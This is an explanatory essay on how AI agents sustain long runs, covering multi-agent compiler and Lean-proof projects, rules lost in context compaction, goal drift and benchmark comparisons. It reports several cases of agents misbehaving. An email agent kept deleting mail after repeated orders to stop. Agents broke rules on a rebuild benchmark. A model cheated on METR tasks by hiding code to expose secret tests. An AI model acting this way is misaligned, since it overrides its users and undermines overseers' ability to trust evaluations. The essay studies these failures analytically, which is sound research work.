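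The agents made steady progress while there were many separate failing tests, since each could work on a different one. They got stuck when they started compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it gave them only a single pass-or-fail result. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler. It compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. With this test, the agents found different bugs in different files.

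This is the clearest evidence that the project's continuity depended on the test. The agents had the same model, code and notes before and after the change, but they made progress only when the test gave each of them a different problem to fix. Although the sessions ran unattended, the project as a whole did not, because Carlini intervened.

Progress slowed near the end, when new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change, but still couldn't get the agents past several obstacles. To start on ordinary PCs, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, so their compiler called GCC for this part. The agents' compiler also produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, called the result "a competent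 textbook implementation", as quoted by Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*.

Files and tests couldn't overcome the limits of the model's ability. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and one of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a program can check it. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a multi-year effort to formalize a proof of the theorem.

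Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude had completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Dozens of agents did the work, rather than a single agent in one long run. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion output tokens, or around 200,000 for each theorem they proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price.

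Anthropic describes the run as "largely autonomous", which is more accurate than "unattended". According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, which gives a day-by-day account of the run from August 7 to 17, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally encouraged the agents or told them what to prioritize, such as finishing one of the major theorems soon. The agents also had a published proof to follow, the large Lean library Mathlib to build on, and 106 files they adapted from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's.

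Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The eleven days apparently don't include these attempts, which contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that a group at Columbia University had built for this kind of work.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that divides a proof among agents. An agent can prove that theorem A follows from B and C before anyone has proved B or C, and the platform then lists B and C as open problems. Other agents can work on them without reading anything about A. Once both have proofs, the platform marks A as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so later work can't undo a step that Lean has accepted. An agent that starts with an empty context window can look at the platform's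 graph of theorems to see what is still missing.

The platform probably helped a lot, because it supplied just what the earlier attempts had lacked. But Anthropic doesn't establish The Next Web's conclusion that the platform was the only difference between failure and success. The successful run also had a new harness for running the agents, and it could use work from the failed attempts. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models in their own smaller projects. In one of those projects, six agents formalized a textbook in 13 days on two $200-a-month subscriptions.

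The record of the run shows how agents built on earlier work. On day 10, one agent took 2 hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written earlier in the run already contained most of the hard mathematics. The proof was in the shared files, so it was available even if it was no longer in any agent's context window.

The agents also reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days looking for one. On the last day, one agent argued that a lemma was true and approved it, but another worked through a case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.

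When the platform marked the whole theorem as proved, an agent warned the team not to announce it yet, because the platform had checked each step separately. Over the next two days, the team recompiled everything and then built it as a single project. Two outside tools confirmed the result, one of them an independent version of Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. Buzzard compiled the code himself and found no sign of cheating.

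### How short sessions add up

With a strict checker, a long project no longer requires an unbroken series of successes. Suppose a project has $n$ pieces, a session has a chance $q$ of completing one correctly, and the checker rejects all incorrect work. The project then takes $n/q$ sessions on average, or 2,000 sessions for 1,000 pieces at a 50% success rate. Without a checker, all 1,000 pieces would have to be right the first time, and the chance of that is about 1 in $10^{301}$. The voting system that solved the Towers of Hanoi used the same principle, but it needed the right answer to win the vote, whereas a checker needs only one correct attempt.

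If the checker also accepts a fraction $e$ of incorrect attempts, the share of accepted pieces that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,e}{q+(1-q)\,e}$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $e = 0.02$, this is about 2%, or 20 bad pieces out of 1,000. One bad piece can make a proof worthless, while in a browser it might only cause a stray plus sign.

The calculation assumes that every piece is within the model's ability. The 16-bit part of the C compiler apparently wasn't, and if $q$ is zero, more sessions don't help. The calculation also assumes that finished pieces stay finished. Prove2Me guarantees this. In the C compiler, each new feature could break an old one, and the tests caught the damage only if they covered it.

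Besides having their bad work rejected, agents need to know what to do next. The compiler's failing tests and the proof's list of unproved theorems showed what was missing. Cursor's agents had a vaguer instruction to implement the web standards, and some worked in depth on rarely used features. That work may have done little to make the browser usable, even if it was correct.

Some of the continuity may also have come from the model's training. Web standards, C compilers and Wiles's proof are all well documented in public, so each new session starts with a rough picture of what the finished product should look like. Agents building something with no public precedent would have to get that picture entirely from their files, and none of the three projects shows how well that would work.

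### What the checkers missed

The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but outsiders soon found common faults. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, discusses a trial in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Many of the bugs that Regehr then found came from confusing signed with unsigned numbers, or 32-bit with 64-bit ones. After a different coding agent fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more. The agents had therefore built a compiler that could do more than pass its own tests, but two weeks of those tests had failed to catch basic mistakes.

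Checkers can't enforce requirements that nobody has written down. Cursor wanted a browser written from scratch, but its agents used existing libraries for parts of the page layout because the instructions didn't list the libraries they couldn't use. The first, simpler version also had a design that couldn't be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Every change could have passed its checks without revealing the design problem.

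Lean is much stricter, but it checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Prove2Me therefore normally has people check the main statements, helped by an agent that translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without having seen the original. This was less of a problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the goal was one line long and one of the outside tools confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version. A badly chosen intermediate statement could waste time but couldn't change the final theorem's meaning. However, the agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, so readers who go by the theorems' names could overestimate what the agents proved.

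The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a proof of the theorem only a few lines long. The logical definition of a function for cutting up text didn't match the compiled version, which produced a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bug wasn't in the kernel, and listing the axioms the proof relies on reveals the trick as an extra axiom. The final build of Anthropic's proof allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, so its agents couldn't have used this trick.

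Lean doesn't check whether a proof is readable or easy to maintain either. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, so they didn't need to know much about the rest of the project, but they kept redoing each other's work. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of lines elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic updated Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

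## Loss and change of instructions during long runs

An agent can work competently for hours and pass every test of its work while no longer doing what its user asked. Sometimes the instruction is no longer in the text given to the model, usually because a summary replaced the earlier history. In other cases the instruction is still there, but the model gives more weight to what has happened since. Saving a copy of the instruction should help with the first problem, but it can't be enough for the second, because the model already has the instruction.

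### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a practice inbox for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that it was archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

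The agent then set out to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, in different words each time, but it carried on until she ran to its computer and killed its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued. Yue's orders to stop were new, so the earlier compaction can't have removed them. They may not have reached the model until it had finished a batch of commands, or the model may have failed to follow them. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but no message in her screenshot was just that word.

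Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply doesn't rule out her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and the agent could have given the same answer without any record of the original. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists compaction as the cause Yue reported. Confirming it would require the summary the agent was working from.

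### Restaging the incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it to suggest mail to delete but to wait for their approval before deleting any. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletions. The agent deleted mail in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

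The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the rule seems to have made deletion much more likely. However, the message to continue came only after compaction, and an agent could mistake it for permission, so some of the deletions might have happened even with the full history.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by making the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then a stretch of unrelated work, then a request that required breaking the rule. Chen ran each model three times on each of nine rules, so every percentage for a single model comes from 27 runs.

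| Model | Violations with no rule | With the rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often than when they were given no rule. This may be because the summary presented that action as the next step, but there were so few runs that the difference could be due to chance.

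The differences between models came mostly from how they wrote summaries. In tests of the five rules about ordinary business, GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. When Chen gave GLM a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, but it never did so after Chen added the rule back to the same summary. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, rather than general confusion after compaction.

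Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for business rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow safety norms without being told, but they can't guess a company's spending limit. A model's generally good behaviour therefore does little to prevent violations of rules that only its user knows.

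Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably makes the 30% higher than it would be in many real harnesses. With a 300-word limit, the rule survived 88% of the time and models broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, it survived 23% of the time and models broke it in 28% of runs.

### What summaries leave out of coding work

The best evidence for stronger models on longer jobs comes from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original. These three rules appear only in the first message, so after compaction the agent sees them only if its summary repeats them.

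The summaries often left out some or all of the three rules, even though the harness explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. On average, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule missing from one can't be recovered in the next. Some of the increase may instead come from a change in which models the averages include. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, and if Opus compacted less often, the later averages come mainly from the models that omit more rules.

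Agents in these runs began to cheat before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down. The loss wasn't visible in the benchmark scores. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly depended on how early the harness compacted the history, even though GPT-5.4's summaries dropped more than half of the rules.

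Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% when a second model judged the same summaries. It dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a forgotten feature request from the code, but it can't work out from the code that the user wanted a certain folder left untouched.

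Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. When they inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, the methods they tested kept only 17% on average. But they tested mostly small open models, plus two methods that don't write summaries. Many of the histories were also separate conversations joined together, so a summary could reasonably omit a rule from the first conversation as irrelevant to the last. Their figure covers only rules about how to proceed, while the largest category in the real sessions was features to build. The real sessions are the better guide to ordinary coding, where roughly a third of such rules disappear at each compaction.

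### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. When Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The agent still worked from the same summary, which could misdescribe the task and so conflict with the rule. In one session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task of deleting promotions and spam.

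Users can also make a rule somewhat more likely to survive. Calling it an important constraint raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with one summarizer. Repeating it over many turns also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

Storing rules separately worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. They then gave a model questions with two possible answers, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. The model chose the answer that followed the rule about 54% of the time with the summary alone, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

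Chen's version reinserts the exact rule after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. Agents didn't become too cautious, and they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. A similar method in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) kept 95% of constraints when it cut the text to a quarter of its length and 80% when it cut the text to a tenth. This method loses a rule only when it fails to identify the text as a rule or runs out of room.

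Some harnesses already do part of this. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that after compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file and its general rules from disk. It reloads rules for specific folders when the agent next works with a matching file. Instructions typed into the chat are not reloaded, and Yue had typed hers there. OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, and the agent wrote her rule into it after the incident.

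Permanent notes preserve an agent's mistakes as well as its rules. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory systems for agents, cites evidence that storing everything can make agents worse, because errors in the memory spread to later work. An agent that reads a false note, such as the one Claudius made in Project Vend about a meeting that never took place, can't easily tell it from a true one. A harness can copy a rule word for word from its source, but a note about what happened is the agent's own account, so someone has to check it against the email or log it describes.

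### Goal drift in a trading simulation

A goal may also lose its influence while the model can still read it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by having agents manage a share portfolio in a simulation where each step was one quarter. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's text, gave the agent the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each share suited only one of these goals, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was pursuing.

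In the first experiment, news reports and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps. They never told it to change its goal, but a pension fund might complain, for example, that green investments were leaving it short of money. Drift was the difference between two shares of the budget:

$$D = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share that the agent put into suitable companies without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero.

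With a prompt that simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely, greatly reduced the drift. Pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have occurred because agents judged that the goal allowed exceptions, which they could do in their first quarter.

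The second experiment is better evidence about long runs. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its real goal of low emissions. The researchers varied the length of the first phase and then watched the agent for 10 more steps. They also measured drift through inaction, where the agent held on to shares in polluting companies that it should have sold.

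All models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, its only error was failing to sell a few of the old shares in the hardest condition. Failing to sell was generally more common than buying the wrong shares. An agent that failed to sell may have partly kept the old goal, or may just not have finished the job. But the researchers also asked the agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest runs, and GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of them, while Sonnet did so in none.

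### Imitation of past actions

A longer first phase puts more text between the goal and the agent's next decision, and also gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing profit. To separate these two possible causes of drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Almost every model drifted much less, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

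They then kept the user's messages but replaced all of the agent's replies and tool calls with meaningless strings. An agent that imitated its earlier replies would also write nonsense and fail to trade, which would count as maximum drift. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment generally also drifted most here. However, most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The test also shows that models copy a broken format, which doesn't establish that they adopt a goal from their past behaviour.

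When models continued each other's histories, GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's first phase than after its own, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong shares after GPT-4o mini's first phase. Most of these differences were not significant either, but all the results point in the same direction. They resemble the results of the running-sum experiments, in which models made more mistakes after reading a record full of mistakes.

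### Newer models and inherited drift

Models improved quickly on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the trading simulation with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a strong prompt, all of them showed little or no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Sonnet usually recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o mini run, so the models might have ranked differently with another run.

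Part of the problem was an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve the goal. Without that sentence, the prompt could be read as allowing an agent to keep the old shares. In a test where the goal changed partway through, several models likewise put all new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt covered existing holdings, though that is debatable.

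In another test, each model continued from its own history. It pursued profit for just 15 steps before the researchers replaced that goal in the system prompt with low emissions. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models nearly always switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the new goal was the only one in their instructions. This is probably the clearest case of a history outweighing a visible instruction.

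The effect also depended on the task. When agents had to sort patients in a simulated emergency room, putting insured patients first, nearly all the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history. Sorting a queue offers fewer choices than managing a portfolio, and each new ordering replaces the last, so agents don't have to undo earlier decisions as they do when they sell old shares.

A developer who replaces the model in a running business, as Andon Labs did at its café, should consider carefully whether to give the new model the old one's full history, because even a better model may continue its predecessor's habits.

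### The Memory Curse

Long histories can also change how agents treat each other. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play games in which everyone does well if all cooperate, but each player can gain in the short run by exploiting the others. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for the highest total reward over time and told them that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. They tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, ran each setting three times, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

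When agents could see no previous rounds, they mostly exploited each other. Cooperation was typically highest when they could see five rounds or fewer, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game it declined as they saw more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% of the time when it could see 80. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length.

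Liu and colleagues think that one hostile move leads to retaliation, which stays in view for dozens of rounds and provokes more. When they replaced the history with invented rounds of cooperation but kept the prompt the same length, much of the cooperation returned. The content of the history therefore mattered more than its length, as in the trading simulation.

These agents earned less when they could see more history. Since every player was a copy of the same model, the extra history made them worse at earning reward, which is what the prompt asked for. It isn't clear that they lost their goal, though, because refusing to trust a player who has repeatedly cheated is sensible, and the prompt didn't ask for kindness.

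Reasoning seemed to worsen the decline in cooperation, which was often smaller when the researchers stopped the models from reasoning before they acted. In the running-sum and trading experiments, by contrast, reasoning mostly protected models from the effects of their own history. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out a sum afresh, but gives a player with 80 rounds of grievances more reasons to retaliate.

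The kind of reasoning may matter too. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from one of the games. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

### What an agent should forget

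Showing agents two rounds instead of 80 discards most of their history, and in these games it often worked well. It would have gone badly for Yue's inbox, because her instruction was among the older messages and would have been dropped. Wang and colleagues tested a method that kept only the five most recent turns, and it lost almost every rule they had placed at the start.

A more selective harness would keep the user's instructions word for word and discard most of the record of the agent's past behaviour. The results for stored rules and for short histories make this look promising, but none of these experiments tested the two together. It would also be hard to decide which parts of the record to discard. If an agent managing a portfolio had bought shares in polluting companies, the harness could discard its reasons for buying them but would need to keep the fact that it owned them.

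## Is sustained running a separate capability? The arguments

An agent can fail a run in which every decision was easy because it drops an instruction, copies an earlier mistake or relies on out-of-date notes. Such failures are one reason to think that staying coherent over time is a separate ability, which a model could lack however good it is at hard tasks. People mean different things by "separate", and the evidence supports some of these meanings much better than others.

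### What "separate" could mean

The weakest claim, that some systems have one ability without the other, is clearly true. The simple program in CEO-Bench ran its company for 500 simulated days and earned more than any agent, although it had no language model and could do nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do every part of running a vending machine, but in one run it reported its daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

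A stronger claim is that the two abilities have different causes. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its steps right and never repairs a mistake. It would pass a 20-step test 98% of the time but complete a 3,000-step run only 5% of the time. A single error rate explains both results, even though the model appears to have skill but lack endurance.

Experiments that keep the difficulty fixed and change only the history are better evidence that failures on long runs and hard tasks have different causes. In the compaction experiments, GLM-5.1 often broke a rule when the summary had left it out but never when it could see the rule, although the forbidden action was equally easy to avoid in both cases.

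The claim that matters most to developers is that the two abilities need different training. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success in running a shop is slow to confirm. Chen and colleagues found in their survey of long-horizon agents that developers learn less from a single pass-or-fail result as tasks get longer, because it doesn't show which of a thousand steps went wrong. Researchers have responded by scoring individual steps. Step scoring should help with a week-long programming task as much as with a month of shopkeeping, so this argument supports training for long tasks in general rather than for endurance in particular.

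### The case for a separate capability

John Schulman's suggestion that long-term coherence was the missing piece assumes that models already had the knowledge for a lot of remote work, that they were doing very little of it, and that lack of coherence best explained the gap. The first two assumptions were reasonable in early 2025. The third was speculation, and later results only partly support it. The best agents now work steadily through a simulated year, yet they earn about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. Agents in real shops have bought things nobody wanted and failed to find customers. If coherence had been the only thing missing, these agents should have done much better.

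Backlund and Petersson made the argument easier to test by choosing a job made up of easy tasks. Their argument holds only if the tasks are easy for the model and the length of the run causes the failures. In the runs that failed at the first late delivery, the tasks were not all easy for the model. A small constant risk of a fatal mistake could explain many of the later failures.

So the argument holds only if agents become more likely to fail as they go, even when the difficulty stays constant. In the running-sum experiments, this happened to models that didn't reason before answering, and in the trading experiments, agents drifted more after a longer first phase. Both effects were much weaker or absent in the best models tested. I think this is decent evidence that endurance was a distinct problem for models up to 2025, and weaker evidence that it still is.

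Another argument is that METR's tasks don't test how an agent handles changes it didn't cause, a new request that interrupts its work, or a three-day wait for a reply. The tasks are self-contained, so nothing changes while the agent works unless the agent changes it.

Of these omissions, outside changes probably matter most, because they can make a correct note false. An agent that wrote down a supplier's price in March may still rely on it in June, after the price has changed, and it can't discover the error by reasoning from the note. Interruptions matter too, because they fill the context window with unrelated text, which made web agents resume the wrong task. Waiting alone should be harmless. But the argument shows only that METR doesn't measure the abilities needed to handle these conditions, which could still improve at the same rate as the ones it does measure.

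### The case against

METR's typical long task is repairing a complex system. To do that, an agent has to remember what it has tried, keep its changes consistent and recover from its errors, and these abilities are most of what people mean by coherence. One improvement could therefore help with both hard tasks and sustained running. For example, an agent that more often notices when an action has failed will finish harder programs and more often notice that a delivery hasn't arrived.

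David Rein, a co-author of METR's original paper, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that the researchers wanted to explain how models could solve olympiad problems and still struggle with something slightly harder than booking a flight. They tried to factor out expertise by timing people who already had it. Rein suggested that this leaves something like the number of actions a task takes, which might be closer to agency in general, but he left the question open.

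Successive Claude models fit this view. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, they needed less and less help from Anthropic's coding harness to keep working. Their 50% time horizons also rose over these releases. METR estimated about two hours for Sonnet 4.5, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file, lists 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic changes many things between releases and could have worked on each ability separately, so their improving together doesn't establish a common cause.

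Also, not every long METR task is a test of endurance. Rein described one in which the agent must break a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. He said this task was more about expertise than a long series of actions. A model could get better at such tasks by learning more cryptography, without getting better at keeping track of a long job. It's unclear how many of the long tasks are like this.

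A further argument against a separate ability is that an agent can do badly at running a shop because of the kind of work involved, rather than how long it lasts. METR staff put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, roughly a sixtieth of its horizon for software. Loss of coherence after two minutes is an implausible explanation for that gap. An agent that codes well for hours but runs a café badly for months may likewise be worse at running cafés than at coding, even over short periods. Blaming the length would require evidence that the agent ran the café well at first and then declined.

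### Endurance as a property of the harness

A third possibility is that running time mostly depends on the software around the model. This would explain how Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, produced a C compiler that would take a person far longer to write. Tests and shared files allowed each short session to continue the work of the last. Cotra notes that well-specified projects of this kind, which would take humans weeks or months, went better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest.

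The million-step Towers of Hanoi run is an even clearer case, since GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no memory of its own, completed it by working out one move at a time. If the harness provides the endurance, it makes little sense to ask how long GPT-4.1 mini can keep going.

But different models get very different results with the same harness. Andon Labs reports that on Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Changing the harness also doesn't always matter much. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source alternative, it reran five models on the same tasks. Their horizons changed by between −35% for GPT-4o and +34% for Sonnet 4.5, but the scores differed significantly for only two of the models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3. METR wasn't trying to make the agents last longer, so the comparison is better evidence about ordinary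 differences between harnesses than about what a purpose-built one could do.

Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. There may be no fixed answer, because the harness's contribution depends on the model. Restating the rules, for example, helps a great deal if the model forgets them but not at all if it never does. It therefore seems best to treat endurance as a property of the whole system, although a better model can take over much of what the harness used to do.

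### Horizons compared with vending-machine balances

If one underlying ability improves results on both measures, models with longer METR horizons should also earn more in Vending-Bench 2. Few models have both figures. METR lists no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, for example, though both are among the ten highest earners on the September leaderboard. The horizons below for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 come from Metavert, which also puts Gemini 3 well under Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours. Faisal reports the GPT-6 Astra estimate from METR's newer suite. The balances come from Andon Labs, except those for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, which come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

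| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Under 4.9 hours | $5,478 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | $6,144 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | $15,515 |

METR (2026) reports three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in some runs. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same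 harness.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two measures. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. Here $\rho$ is 0.9 with either figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, because in each case horizon and earnings put exactly one pair of models in a different order. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, it is slightly shorter than Opus 4.6's, but Sol earned more. If it is 71 hours or more, it is longer than GPT-6 Astra's, but Sol earned much less.

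The correlation of 0.9 is not conclusive, because it comes from only five models. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orderings would give a correlation at least this high, so the probability of getting one by chance is about 4%. The reversal between Sol and Opus 4.6 is not good evidence of a real difference either, since their balances differ by about $1,600 and each has a margin of more than $1,300. The table also leaves out Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their horizons are close to those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 and have wide intervals, so adding them would probably produce more reversals.

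Adding one model with a doubtful score could weaken the correlation. Claude Fable 5.2, which recognized the benchmark, came only twelfth, according to 新智元. That rank probably puts its balance just below Opus 4.6's. The comparison doesn't include METR's horizon for it, but if that horizon were the longest of all, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. The drop might only reflect that the model identified the run as a likely test.

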